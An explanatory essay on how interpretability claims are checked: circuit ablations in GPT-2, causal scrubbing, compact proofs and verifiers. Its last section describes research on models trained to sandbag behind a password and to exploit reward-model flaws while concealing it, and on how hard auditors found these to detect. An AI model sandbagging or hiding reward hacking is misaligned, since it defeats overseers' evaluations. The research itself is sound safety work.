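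Gupta and colleagues argue that a method that can't find the right circuit in networks with planted circuits will not give faithful results on the largest models. That is plausible, although a method could also fail because of a peculiarity of these networks, such as their small gradients. Success is weaker evidence about how a method will do on large models, since it may work only because the planted mechanism is simple.

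A trained network may also lack a single right answer to check findings against. In a built network, the builder decides what counts as the mechanism. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, lists as an open question whether explanations of mechanisms have an objective ground truth. If several accounts of a trained network fit equally well, a check that accepts more than one of them isn't necessarily faulty.

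The choice of wrong explanations matters as much as the choice of network. Random changes to a label are easy to produce in large numbers, but an AI system is more likely to make a subtle mistake, such as writing "ground transportation" when the right label is "road transport". Researchers could collect such mistakes by having AI systems explain the functions and networks built for benchmarks with known answers, then count how many of the wrong explanations a check accepts.

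## Intervention experiments on circuits

Nobody designed the circuits in a trained language model, so a checker has no known correct circuit to compare a claim against and must rely on experiments. The usual test is to ablate everything outside the claimed circuit and measure how well the remaining components do the task. A second test removes the circuit to see whether the network can still do the task. Both tests take little work once somebody has specified the circuit, but the results depend on how the checker removes components, and mutually incompatible explanations can pass.

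### The circuit that picks "Mary"

The best-studied example completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced this behaviour in GPT-2 small, which has 144 attention heads. An attention head is a component that carries information from earlier words to a later position in the text. They claim that 26 heads do most of the work, in three steps:

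1. Find all the names in the sentence (Mary, John, John).
2. Remove any name that appears twice (John).
3. Output the remaining name (Mary).

Duplicate-token heads detect the repeated name. Inhibition heads make the name-mover heads attend less to it, and the name-mover heads copy the other name to the output.

Wang and colleagues measured performance by the logit difference, the network's raw score for the right name minus its score for the wrong one. The full network averaged 3.56 over 100,000 sentences, equivalent to odds of about 35 to 1 in favour of the right name.

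The researchers ran the circuit alone by replacing the output of every other head with its average over sentences with the same grammar but three unrelated names. The average preserves what those sentences have in common and erases information about which name appears twice. The circuit then scored about 3.10, or 87% of the full network's score, a percentage called its faithfulness. They replaced only the outputs of attention heads and left the multi-layer perceptrons in place, although the network can't do the task without most of these perceptrons.

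A faithful circuit can still omit half the mechanism, as in the earlier example where either of two nodes could produce the output alone. Removing the claimed circuit would reveal the omission, because the network would still give the right answer.

GPT-2 small has backup components of this kind. When Wang and colleagues removed all the name mover heads, the score fell by only 5% because other heads took over. They added eight of these backup heads to the circuit.

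They then tested completeness more systematically. If the circuit is complete, removing any group of its heads should affect the circuit and the full network similarly. With 26 heads there are about 67 million such groups, so they tried three kinds:

- For ten random groups, the circuit and the network still had similar scores.
- The same was true when they removed all the heads with one role, such as the name movers.
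- They also built ten groups one head at a time, choosing heads to make the scores differ as much as possible. The largest difference was 3.09, or 87% of the network's original score.

Like many feature labels, the circuit therefore passed when tested on samples but failed when somebody searched for failures. A simpler circuit without the backup heads was about as faithful. It did worse on the first two kinds of group, but the search, which was the hardest test, found similarly large differences for both circuits and so gave no reason to prefer the fuller one.

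Many researchers now use a quicker test of completeness, which is to remove the whole circuit and see how badly the network does. This takes one more measurement, but a circuit full of superfluous components can pass it too. (Proving that a circuit has no superfluous parts can be much harder.)

### The work of finding and retesting

Wang and colleagues found the circuit by working backwards from the output. They replaced the signal that one head sends to a chosen target with the signal it sends when the sentence has three unrelated names, and measured how far the score fell. They first targeted the output, which led them to the name movers. They then targeted the name movers, which led them to the inhibition heads, and repeated the process to find earlier heads.

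The search included at least five rounds of this kind. Each round could patch up to 144 heads, so five rounds could take 720 measurements, each averaged over many sentences. Retesting the circuit's faithfulness takes two measurements, one for the circuit and one for the full network, plus the runs needed to compute the averages.

Neither number is large for such a small network. The researchers' time probably mattered more, because they had to decide which signal to trace next and work out what each head was doing. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) note in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* that finding circuits has historically taken researchers a great deal of effort. They released software that makes it quicker to rerun such tests in different ways.

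When the search for a circuit is automated, how much harder finding is than checking depends on the method. Conmy and colleagues' algorithm tests connections one at a time, and even the small Gemma 2 2B has more than 79,000 of them. Finding a circuit this way could take tens of thousands of tests, while checking it takes one. Other methods use gradients to estimate the importance of every connection in a single backward pass through the network. Finding a candidate circuit then takes about as little computation as checking one, but the candidate may fail the check because it is based on estimates.

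### How the test affects the score

Miller and colleagues list six choices that a checker makes when ablating a network: what size of component to use, whether to ablate components or the connections between them, what value to insert, at which words to insert it, whether to destroy or restore information, and whether to intervene on the circuit or on the rest of the network. The options they list allow up to 384 combinations, although not all make sense. No two of the seven earlier papers they compared made the same six choices.

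The value that a checker inserts determines what information the ablated component still passes on.

| Inserted value | What still gets through | Difficulty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Zero | Nothing | Later components may rely on the usual level |
| Value from a run with noise added to the input | A distorted signal | The network may be far from its normal state |
| Average over other sentences | Whatever those sentences have in common | The result depends on the set of sentences |
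| Value from one other sentence | That sentence's information | The result depends on the sentence |

For the ablation, Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with three different names. One name always appears twice in the original sentences, and an average over those would preserve the information that a name is repeated, so the ablated heads could pass part of the answer to the circuit. Using three different names prevents this and makes the test harder.

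The choice between ablating components and ablating connections also changes the claim being tested. Wang and colleagues' circuit specifies which heads influence which others, but they tested it by ablating whole heads. This leaves every connection between the circuit's heads intact, including connections that aren't part of the circuit. Ablating connections is a stricter test because it can remove those too. Miller and colleagues found that faithfulness scores are highly sensitive to choices like these, and concluded that a score reflects the researcher's method as well as the circuit.

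The metric can also miss differences between the circuit and the network. If the network's logit difference is 3 on each of two sentences, and the circuit's is 6 on one and 0 on the other, both average 3, but the circuit matches the network on neither sentence. The logit difference also depends only on the logits of the two names, so a circuit could score well while making "the" the most likely next word.

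A circuit can also fail by scoring far higher than the network it is supposed to explain, because a faithful circuit's logit difference should equal the full model's. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports one circuit whose logit difference was 3.48 times the full model's and another, in a different model, whose ratio was 0.07.

Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, found out how the "Mary" circuit can outperform its network. They wrote sentences on which the three-step method should fail. In one version, "Mary was happy" comes before "John gave a drink to", so both names appear twice and removing duplicates leaves no name. In another, Mary appears three times. They ran the network and the circuit on 200 sentences of each kind.

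| Sentences | Network's logit difference | Circuit's logit difference | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 3.484 | 3.119 | 0.895 |
| Mary appears twice | 2.118 | 2.722 | 1.285 |
| Mary appears three times | 1.227 | 3.174 | 2.586 |

The full network does worse on the new sentences, but the circuit does almost as well as before. The ablation causes this difference. In the full network, the heads that detect duplicates receive information from both repeated names. The circuit includes only the path from the second "John", the only one needed for the original sentences. Ablating the other paths leaves "John" as the only name those heads can detect as a duplicate, so the test itself leads the circuit to the right answer.

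This check took a few hundred short runs, but somebody had to suspect that a second repeated name would cause trouble. Wang and colleagues had already written similar sentences and found that the network preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, but they didn't run the circuit on those sentences.

Nainani and colleagues then looked for circuits on the new sentences. These circuits contained every head of the original circuit and most of its connections, with 92% overlap for the first kind of sentence and 85% for the second. The claim about which heads matter therefore held up much better than the claim that they carry out the three steps.

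### Formal tests and repeated searches

*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) replaces informal judgements about circuits with three statistical tests. The equivalence test checks whether the circuit and the full network are equally likely to outperform each other. The independence test removes the circuit and checks whether the performance of what remains is statistically independent of the full network's performance. The minimality test checks for connections whose removal makes no significant difference, correcting for the number of connections tested.

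A circuit fails the equivalence test if it outperforms the network too often, which an average score can hide. Detecting this requires enough test sentences. Suppose a circuit outperforms the network on 70% of sentences. With 20 sentences, the expected split is 14 to 6. A circuit that was only as good as the network would produce a split at least that uneven about 12% of the time, so the result would not be significant at the 5% level. With 200 sentences, the expected split is 140 to 60, which would almost never happen by chance.

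Searches can also return different circuits for the same behaviour. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, a 2025 conference paper by Chen, Zhu and colleagues, attributes much of this variation to redundant connections. Suppose either of two connections is enough to activate a component. If a search tries removing the first, the behaviour doesn't change, so the search leaves that connection out. Removing the second then breaks the behaviour, so the search keeps it. In the opposite order, it would keep the first. Either circuit is faithful but incomplete, because it omits the other connection.

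Chen and colleagues address this by running a second experiment in the opposite direction. They run the network on an altered sentence and restore one connection at a time. Restoring either of the two spare connections is now enough to produce an effect, so the search finds both. This experiment can miss connections that only work together, so they combine it with the first, which roughly doubles the number of interventions.

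Chen and colleagues compared circuits of equal size on three tasks in GPT-2 small. Removing the circuits found by the combined method did noticeably more damage to the network, so these circuits were more complete, and they were about as faithful. They also varied less between runs. For the "Mary" task, Chen and colleagues repeated each search with 30 random seeds and compared circuits of 1,000 connections. On average, circuits from the standard version of Conmy and colleagues' algorithm differed from one another by about 22 more connections than circuits from the combined version did. Circuits from a method that learns which connections to keep differed by about 90 more than those from the combined version.

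A circuit can also change with the examples that define the task. In *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, Sun (2025) divided addition into 64 subtasks by the number of digits in each number, from one to eight. For each subtask, Sun ranked every connection in Gemma 2 2B by importance, then compared the rankings. Subtasks whose rankings correlated at 0.6 or higher formed about five families, including one for numbers of equal length. With a cut-off of 0.4, all 64 subtasks formed one family, but no two had identical rankings.

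The differences between families matched differences in behaviour. The model's accuracy sometimes changed by more than 20% when the longer number came second instead of first. Researchers who claim to have found "the addition circuit" should therefore specify which sums it covers.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* reports that circuits are rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once, and that they typically explain 60% to 80% of the variation in a behaviour. It recommends repeating an analysis with other random seeds, settings and wordings. Testing all combinations of five seeds, three settings and four wordings would take 60 analyses, many of which require searching for the circuit again. Checking that a finding is stable can therefore take far more work than producing it.

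### Several explanations that all pass

More than one explanation may get a perfect score on these tests. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, 2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute the XOR of two inputs. The network was small enough for them to try every possible circuit.

The researchers looked for explanations in two ways. One was to find circuits that compute XOR by themselves, then interpret each neuron as a logic gate such as AND or OR. The other was to start with an algorithm and look for neurons that match its steps. They tested these matches with interchange interventions, which were also used to train the InterpBench networks. An interchange intervention replaces the value of a step in the algorithm, and the activations of the matching neurons, with their values from another input. A match is perfect if the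 algorithm and the network always give the same output afterwards.

| What they counted | Number that passed perfectly |
| --- | --- |
| Circuits that compute XOR alone | 85 |
| Interpretations of those circuits as logic gates | 45,543, or about 536 per circuit |
| Algorithms, of the two they tested by intervention | 2 |
| Ways to match those two algorithms to neurons | 159 |

The activations of even a single neuron can fit more than one interpretation. Suppose a neuron's activation is 0 when both inputs are 0, 1 when one of them is 1, and 2 when both are. The neuron computes OR if we count any activation above 0.5 as "on", and AND if we count only activations above 1.5. Both interpretations remain possible if the later steps can be interpreted to match.

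The counts overstate the disagreement somewhat, because adding an unnecessary connection to a perfect circuit can produce another perfect circuit. But choosing the sparsest circuit still left more than one explanation. When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training the network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, though the decline was no longer significant beyond four gates.

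Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that these networks are very different from language models. They also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. This makes it less likely that the problem disappears with size, but it doesn't show how many explanations would fit a particular behaviour of a language model.

The number of algorithms that fit also depends on how freely a checker may match an algorithm's steps to activations. With no restrictions, an interchange test shows almost nothing. Take a layer of an XOR network that has a different pattern of activations for each of the four inputs, and this algorithm:

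`P = A OR B,  Q = NOT (A AND B),  output = P AND Q`

The checker makes a table that assigns each combination of P and Q any pattern that makes the network output P AND Q. For P = 1 and Q = 1, the table could list the pattern for the input (1, 0). Whenever the test changes P or Q, the checker looks up the new combination and inserts the listed pattern. The network's output always matches the algorithm's, even if the layer only stores the two inputs and never computes P or Q. A similar table would work for any other algorithm that computes XOR. A limit on how the algorithm is matched to the network, such as requiring separate neurons for each step, is therefore part of the claim and needs its own justification.

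Intervening on part of a layer's activations can also mislead. According to Méloux and colleagues, Makelov and colleagues (2023) warned that it may activate dormant pathways, which can produce the expected effect without being part of the network's normal mechanism.

Patching can make a network appear to use a direction that it doesn't use. Suppose one neuron is 1 when Mary comes first in the sentence and 0 otherwise, but has no effect on the output. A second neuron could change the output but is always 0 in normal use. A checker takes a sentence in which Mary doesn't come first and patches the direction that weights both neurons equally, using its value from a sentence in which she does. This changes the activations from (0, 0) to (0.5, 0.5). The second neuron is now active and changes the output, so the checker wrongly concludes that the network uses this direction to represent which name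 comes first.

Wu and colleagues (2024), whose method finds such directions, replied that the method's explanations still let researchers predict and control the network's behaviour. Méloux and colleagues consider the dispute resolved once each side states what it wants from an explanation. The reply is convincing if the goal is to steer the network, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know how the network works when nobody intervenes.

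### What the components do

Anyone with the list of heads can easily check the claim that 26 heads recover 87% of the logit difference on a given set of sentences, with a stated form of ablation. They can rerun the test without understanding what any of the heads does.

A claim about what the heads do needs a new hypothesis and a new experiment for each role. To test whether the name movers copy names, Wang and colleagues calculated what each would output if it attended only to one name. That name was among the top five words more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. For the duplicate-token heads, they confirmed on random text that the heads attend to earlier copies of a word. They omitted further checks of how these heads detect duplicates, for lack of time. So even a team that had already found the circuit did not finish checking what its parts do. (An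 AI system may also know the published roles already, as GPT-5 seems to in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026).)

When several explanations pass the available tests, researchers need another way to choose between them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, cite two papers that proposed mutually inconsistent but apparently valid mechanisms for the same algorithmic task. They propose judging explanations by criteria from the philosophy of science, which they call explanatory virtues. The virtues they consider most important include simplicity, success on data that were not available when the explanation was devised, and being hard to vary. An explanation is hard to vary if any small change to it loses more in accuracy than it gains in simplicity.

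Nainani and colleagues' sentences test whether the three-step method works on new data, and it fails. Adding an exception for sentences in which both names appear twice could save the method, but it would complicate the method and would not explain why the network still usually picks the right name. Ayonrinde and Jaburi rate circuit explanations well for accuracy and testable predictions but poorly for unification, because researchers usually explain one behaviour at a time and pay little attention to how circuits relate.

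These criteria still leave room for disagreement. Ayonrinde and Jaburi give three measures of simplicity: the number of parts in an explanation, the length of its description, and the length of the shortest program that produces it. The measures can rank the same two explanations differently, and it is an open question which suits neural networks.

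## Testing a claim to have the whole mechanism

The circuit that picks "Mary" recovers 87% of the network's score on the original test sentences. Wang and colleagues claimed only that its 26 heads account for most of the network's performance, so the missing 13% doesn't refute them. A gap like this would count against a claim to have the whole mechanism, such as the earlier claim that a small network adds hours on a clock face by adding angles and that nothing else in it matters.

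The usual measure of incompleteness is unexplained loss. A network's loss is its average error on a set of inputs. The checker scrambles everything the explanation treats as irrelevant and measures how much the loss rises. The rise can be small even if the explanation omits a separate mechanism, because the average depends on how often the network uses that mechanism. If a mechanism matters on only one input in 1,000, removing it changes accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points.

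### Causal scrubbing

In 2022, Chan and colleagues turned this idea into a systematic test in *Causal Scrubbing*, a paper from the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research. The researcher writes the hypothesis as a graph whose nodes are steps of a calculation, and matches each node to a part of the network. Everything outside the graph counts as irrelevant. A program can then derive the test from the graph.

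The post's example, slightly simplified, is a network that decides whether the first or second of three numbers is greater than 3. Suppose the numbers run from 0 to 9. Under the hypothesis, part A checks the first number, part B checks the second, and part D outputs "true" if either check succeeds. The third number and another part, C, are irrelevant. For the input (5, 6, 7), the test goes as follows:

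1. D should be true. Pick a random input for which D should also be true, such as (8, 0, 4).
2. On that input, A should be true and B false. For A, pick a random input whose first number is greater than 3, such as (4, 9, 1). For B, pick one whose second number is not, such as (7, 2, 5).
3. Give A the first number it needs, 4, and take everything else that feeds into A from a random input. Do the same for B and its second number, 2.
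4. Take C's activation from a random input.
5. Compute the output and compare it with the right answer for (5, 6, 7).

If the hypothesis is right, the output is still "true", although none of the original numbers remain. The program repeats this for many inputs and averages the loss.

Suppose somebody claims that the network checks only the first number. B is irrelevant under this claim, so it gets a random activation. The first number is greater than 3 on 60% of inputs, and the output stays correct on all of these. On the other 40%, the output depends on B's random value, which matches the correct value 52% of the time. The scrubbed network is therefore correct on 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.52 = 80.8% of inputs.

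That sounds high, but "true" is the right answer for 84% of inputs, so even unrelated answers often match. If we shuffle the right answers among the inputs, the network's outputs match 73.1% of them. The score takes this as zero:

`recovered = (scrubbed − shuffled) / (original − shuffled) = (80.8 − 73.1) / (100 − 73.1) ≈ 0.29`

Redwood Research applied the same formula to loss in a small transformer that decides whether a string of parentheses is balanced. The first hypothesis named three attention heads and what each checks, such as whether the string has equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses. Adding an account of how two of the heads perform their checks gave a score of 88%, and adding one for the third head instead gave 84%. Adding both lowered the score to 72%. A more specific hypothesis permits more replacements, so it has more chances to fail.

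These percentages can make an explanation look more complete than it is. The network's own loss was 0.0003. If shuffled answers gave a loss of 3, a score of 88% would mean a loss of about 0.36, or 1,200 times the network's own.

The second test concerned induction heads, which help a language model continue a phrase it has seen before, such as predicting "Potter" after a second "Harry". In a two-layer model without multi-layer perceptrons, the simple account of these heads recovered 35% of the performance. The researchers then allowed the heads to compare three consecutive tokens instead of one and made other changes, and the score rose to 86%. They used the test to improve the explanation as well as to check it.

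### Wrong hypotheses that pass

*Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* tests the method on artificial graphs with known answers. One graph adds four digits in a particular order, and the hypotheses cover all 24 possible orders. Hypotheses that got more of the order wrong had higher losses, as they should.

Another graph adds several digits and a last number that is either 1 or −1, but its answer is always 2 too high. The false hypothesis that the last number is irrelevant scores 100% when the test replaces that number at random. Half the time, the replacement equals the original and the error is still 2. A quarter of the time, −1 replaces 1 and the error falls to 0, and in the remaining quarter 1 replaces −1 and the error rises to 4. The average error is therefore still 2. The hypothesis gets a perfect score even though the graph does much better than chance, since shuffled answers gave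 an average error of 6.

The post calls this cancellation and recommends looking at the loss on individual inputs. Here, the average squared error would also have exposed the mistake, because it rises from 4 to 6.

Cancellation can also hide a rare mechanism completely. Suppose part C in the earlier network reverses the answer on one input in 1,000, so the network is right 99.9% of the time. Scrubbing gives each input the activation of C from some other input, which changes where the mistakes occur but not how often. Accuracy stays at 99.9%, so the unexplained loss is zero, even though C controls the answer whenever it is active. Scrubbing still changes the output on about 0.2% of inputs, which an input-by-input comparison would detect.

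Readers disagreed in the comments about whether to compare outputs in this way. One objection was that networks contain random interference between features. An explanation of why a network performs well needn't reproduce this noise, but comparing outputs would penalise it for leaving the noise out. The reply was that a leftover circuit may add harmless noise on one set of inputs and ruin performance on another. The reply is right when someone claims to have the whole mechanism, because that claim covers the noise too.

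Redwood Research had warned that the method can accept false or incomplete hypotheses. Redwood regards an explanation of a network as an argument that later arguments can overturn, and it suggested letting an adversary add details to a hypothesis to see whether the score changes. In reply to the post *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, one of the method's authors wrote that false hypotheses can make true predictions, and that a checker could use the worst set of replacements the hypothesis permits instead of a random one. One of the post's authors agreed that this would probably avoid the problems in its main examples, but thought it might give less information about how wrong a hypothesis is.

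In the worst case, every input would get the activation that reverses the answer, which would cut accuracy from 99.9% to zero and expose part C. But someone has to find that activation, and causal scrubbing can only use inputs from the data it receives. If the trigger never occurs in that data, no permitted replacement will reveal it. The method also can't distinguish two features that always occur together in the data, or two algorithms that give the same results within a single node. For example, a node for "sorts the list" passes whichever sorting method the network uses.

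The team that developed the method gave up interpretability research a few months after publishing it. In a later review of the method, one member wrote that nobody had produced a very faithful explanation of anything larger than a toy model. He thought others had avoided the test partly because it is tedious to implement and partly because it makes their explanations look bad, rightly in his view. Another researcher replied that a published explanation of modular addition, the task in the clock-face example, had held up quite well.

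### Turning an explanation into a proof

Causal scrubbing gives random values to the parts an explanation treats as irrelevant, but a proof has to allow for the worst values those parts could take. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, use an explanation to prove a lower bound on a network's accuracy. Each proof consists of a program that computes the bound from the network's weights and a mathematical argument that, for any weights, the bound does not exceed the true accuracy.

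A wrong explanation produces only a low number here, not a false guarantee. The checker needs to verify the argument only once for all networks of the same design, and then run the program on each.

The team trained 151 transformers to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each has one layer, one attention head and about 8,300 parameters, counting its weight matrices. On average, they were right on 99.92% of the 16.8 million possible inputs. Each network attends most to the largest number and copies it to the output. A number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as a number one smaller, so in (12, 40, 41, 3) the 41 gets roughly 77% of the attention and the 40 gets most of the rest.

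The researchers wrote 102 proof strategies that use different amounts of this explanation. They judged each strategy by how close the accuracy it guarantees is to the true accuracy, and by how many arithmetic operations the program takes. The table shows averages over all 151 networks.

| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy | Operations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Brute force: run every input | 99.92% | 140 trillion |
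| Run only inputs with at most three different numbers | 95.3% | 34 million |
| Use the full explanation and bound the parts separately | 70.2% | 2 million |
| The same without a refinement for parts that vary together | 34.9% | 2 million |
| Use the most simplified account of attention | 31.6% | 2 million |

The second proof takes about four million times fewer operations than brute force. It works because the head averages what it attends to. So if the network is right on inputs that combine 41 and 3 with only 12, such as (12, 12, 41, 3), and with only 40, such as (40, 40, 41, 3), it must also be right on (12, 40, 41, 3). The third proof takes 16 times fewer operations than the second, but the accuracy it guarantees is 25 percentage points lower.

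The loss comes from assuming worst cases that can't occur together. Suppose one part of the network adds 5 to the right answer's score when the last number is even and nothing when it is odd, and another part does the opposite. Their sum is always 5, but a proof that takes the worst case of each part separately can guarantee only 0. The refinement in the table partly corrects this by grouping terms that vary together.

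Even a good bound does not rule out another mechanism. A guarantee of 95.3% accuracy leaves about 790,000 inputs unaccounted for, although the networks get only about 13,000 wrong. An explanation gains support when it makes a good bound provable with little computation. A high bound alone is not evidence for an explanation, because brute force gives the best bound without explaining anything. Gross and colleagues also count how many numbers a proof leaves unexplained. Brute force leaves about a billion (64 output scores for every input), and the proofs that use the explanation leave between 4,000 and 16,000.

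Among proofs of the same length, bounds were tighter for networks that more closely fit the simplified account of attention. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore see compact proofs as a way to grade causal explanations found by any method. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) applies the approach to networks that combine elements of a mathematical group, such as two ways of reordering a list. There, a more detailed explanation gave a tighter bound without a longer proof.

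A low bound is harder to interpret, because the explanation may be wrong, or it may be right about a network whose small errors are hard to bound. When Gross and colleagues simplified each weight matrix involved in attention separately, the worst-case error of the product was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee useless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up. As one option, they suggest settling for typical-case guarantees, which would give up certainty, much like the checker in the no-coincidence conjecture.

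*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) identifies another obstacle, that somebody had to write a proof by hand for each network and task. It shows how, in principle, to derive one automatically from a crosscoder, a kind of sparse autoencoder that reconstructs many layers from one set of features. The proof bounds the error at each layer by the error carried over from the previous layer, multiplied by the most that the layer can amplify it, plus a new error. If each of 12 layers could triple an error and added 0.1, the final bound would be

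`0.1 × (1 + 3 + 3² + ... + 3¹¹) ≈ 26,600`

even if the real errors mostly cancelled. For a language model with 33 million parameters that writes simple stories, the bounds were useful within a single multi-layer perceptron but not for the whole model.

Much of the new error arises because several features affect the same neuron. The researchers therefore trained crosscoders with a penalty that encouraged one feature to dominate each neuron. This raised the dominant feature's average share from 30% to 60% with almost no loss in reconstruction. In one layer, with a stronger penalty, the dominant features alone kept 63% of the performance that the full reconstruction recovered, compared with 10% for an ordinary crosscoder.

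### Certification by neural-network verifiers

A neural-network verifier is a program that tries to prove a property for every input in a continuous region, such as all small changes to an image. Hadad and colleagues use one to check that a circuit agrees with its network. They join the network and a copy of the circuit into one larger network, then use the verifier to check whether any input in the region makes the two outputs differ by more than a set tolerance.

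Joining the network and the circuit in one calculation lets the verifier account for what they share. Suppose the network outputs 3x + 0.1y and the circuit outputs 3x, with x and y between 0 and 1. Bounding the outputs separately gives 0 to 3.1 for the network and 0 to 3 for the circuit, which shows only that they differ by at most 3.1. In the combined calculation, the 3x terms cancel, so the difference is at most 0.1.

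For input robustness, the network and circuit receive the same input, and the parts outside the circuit have fixed values. For patching robustness, the circuit keeps its original input while the parts outside it take any values they could have in the full network on inputs from the region. Patching robustness therefore covers a range of values instead of the usual choice of zeros or averages.

The experiments used standard image classifiers for handwritten digits (MNIST), small photographs (CIFAR-10), traffic signs (GTSRB) and camera images from a taxiing aircraft (TaxiNet). The search for circuits removed components one at a time and checked each removal either on sampled inputs or with the verifier. The table gives averages over 100 circuits for input robustness.

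| Images | Search time, sampling | Search time, verifier | Sampled circuits that agree over the whole region | Circuit size, sampling and verifier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.23 s | 2,971 s | 46.5% | 16.5 and 19.2 |
| MNIST | 0.31 s | 612 s | 19.2% | 12.6 and 15.8 |
| GTSRB | 0.11 s | 991 s | 27.6% | 28.9 and 29.6 |
| TaxiNet | 0.01 s | 180 s | 9.5% | 5.8 and 6.8 |

Every circuit found with the verifier agreed over the whole region, because the search kept only removals that passed. For patching robustness, 33% to 63% of the circuits found with zeros or averages passed, and the slowest verified search, on CIFAR-10, took 90 minutes on average.

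These times are for finding circuits. The search queries the verifier about each component in turn, while checking a finished circuit against the same region takes one query, so checking takes much less computation than finding. However, the guarantee covers only small regions around chosen images, and it doesn't cover any explanation of what the components do.

*Certified Circuits* (2026) offers a different guarantee, that the search would return the same circuit after a limited number of changes to the dataset. Its method repeats the search on randomly reduced datasets and abstains on components whose role is uncertain. This addresses the instability of circuit searches, but a stable circuit can still be incomplete.

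In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) apply verifiers to language models one layer at a time. Researchers often explain a substitute for a layer, either a sparse autoencoder or a transcoder, which approximates a multi-layer perceptron using only a few active features. A complete explanation of the substitute is a complete explanation of the layer only if the two match.

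Ladner and Althoff define a region that contains every version of a sentence made by swapping in synonyms, and bound the stand-in's largest error within it. In an early layer of GPT-2, the error of the stand-in, a sparse autoencoder, was typically below 1, comparable to how much the synonyms shift the model's own activations. In later layers the errors were much larger. A direct search for bad inputs also found larger errors in those layers, so overestimation by the verifier doesn't explain the increase.

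Retraining one autoencoder with the verifier's bounds as part of the objective cut the certified error by about 90%. Even then, the verifier could guarantee for only two or three of the 20 most active features that they would stay in the top 20 when words were replaced with synonyms. This may be partly due to the model itself, because replacing a single word with a synonym changed its next-token prediction 21% of the time.

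### What the producer has to supply

The methods have succeeded on very different scales.

| Method | Largest success | Where it falls short |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Causal scrubbing | Induction heads in a two-layer language model, 86% recovered | "Mediocre" results on the "Mary" circuit in GPT-2 small, according to one of the method's authors |
| Compact proofs | Whole one-layer transformers with about 8,300 parameters | No useful bound for a whole model with 33 million parameters |
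| Verified circuits | Standard image classifiers, in small regions around images | Verifiers don't yet scale to state-of-the-art models |
| Verified stand-ins | Single layers of GPT-2 and other open language models | Certificates for separate layers don't combine into one for the model |

The last limit arises because verifiers can't yet carry a region of inputs through a whole language model. Ladner and Althoff had to build a new region at each layer from activations they collected there.

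Brute force is the only strict check that needs nothing from the producer, and it is impossible for language models. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible inputs of ten tokens. The proofs for the four-number task don't need brute force because people had already worked out the mechanism and found an argument that uses it. Running the finished program takes a few million operations, which an ordinary computer can do in well under a second.

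A proof is the best case for the premise that findings are easier to check than to produce. The checker doesn't have to trust the producer, and an AI system could search for the proof for as long as necessary. But the checker saves work only if the producer finds a short proof, and nobody has done that for a whole language model of practical size. Without a short proof, the checker must either do the missing analysis or accept a weaker test.

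A short explanation can still be slow to check, just as a few lines of code can take years to run. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) proposes description length as a measure of an explanation's quality, but acknowledges that standard measures of complexity assume unlimited computing power and so model people poorly. To make checking quick, the producer has to supply an explanation that also shortens the calculation, as the account of attention does for the four-number networks.

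## Blind audits and claims that something is absent

Someone who claims that a language model has no hidden objective has no mechanism to describe and cannot prove the claim with present methods, so they can only show a checker a search that found nothing.

It is much easier to prove that something is present than that it is absent. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) trained language models to sandbag, or score below their real ability on a test. These models performed normally only if the prompt contained a password. Anyone with the password can prove that a model sandbags if they give it about 100 questions with and without the password. A team of auditors who didn't have the password spent 160 person-hours on five models and classified only one correctly.

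To establish that a model never sandbags, auditors would have to rule out every possible trigger, so trying one wrong password proves almost nothing. The claim that a network has no hidden objective is even broader. It covers every input, every set of components, and every form the objective could take, including forms nobody has thought of.

Reporting "I found nothing" takes no effort, and a careless search is more likely to end in that report than a careful one. A checker therefore can't judge the search by its result. They have to search again more thoroughly, because a second search with the same blind spots won't reveal what the first one missed.

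### Auditing games

Researchers can learn how often a search succeeds by planting something in a model and asking people who don't know what it is to find it. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks et al., 2025) describes such a test. Marks and colleagues trained a language model to exploit flaws in reward models, which are separate networks that developers often use in place of human raters to score a model's answers during training. They also trained it to conceal that it did so. The training included invented documents about 52 of these flaws, such as giving higher scores to answers that recommend films or write numbers with needless decimals.

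*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective. Marks and colleagues also tested two indirect ways of making the model reveal it. When the model wrote the user's next message, 1.2% of samples revealed something about the flaws. When it continued a text about the assistant in the third person, 11.4% did. At these rates, a 95% chance of at least one clue takes about 250 samples with the first method and 25 with the second, so neither search takes much work.

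Both methods essentially failed on a replication. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) gave Meta's Llama 3.3 70B the same objective through somewhat different training, then ran each method 100 times. If only 1.2% of samples truly contained a clue, 100 samples would include none about 30% of the time, so the failure is convincing mainly for the third-person method. An auditor who expected a clue in one sample out of nine would have been far too confident after finding none.

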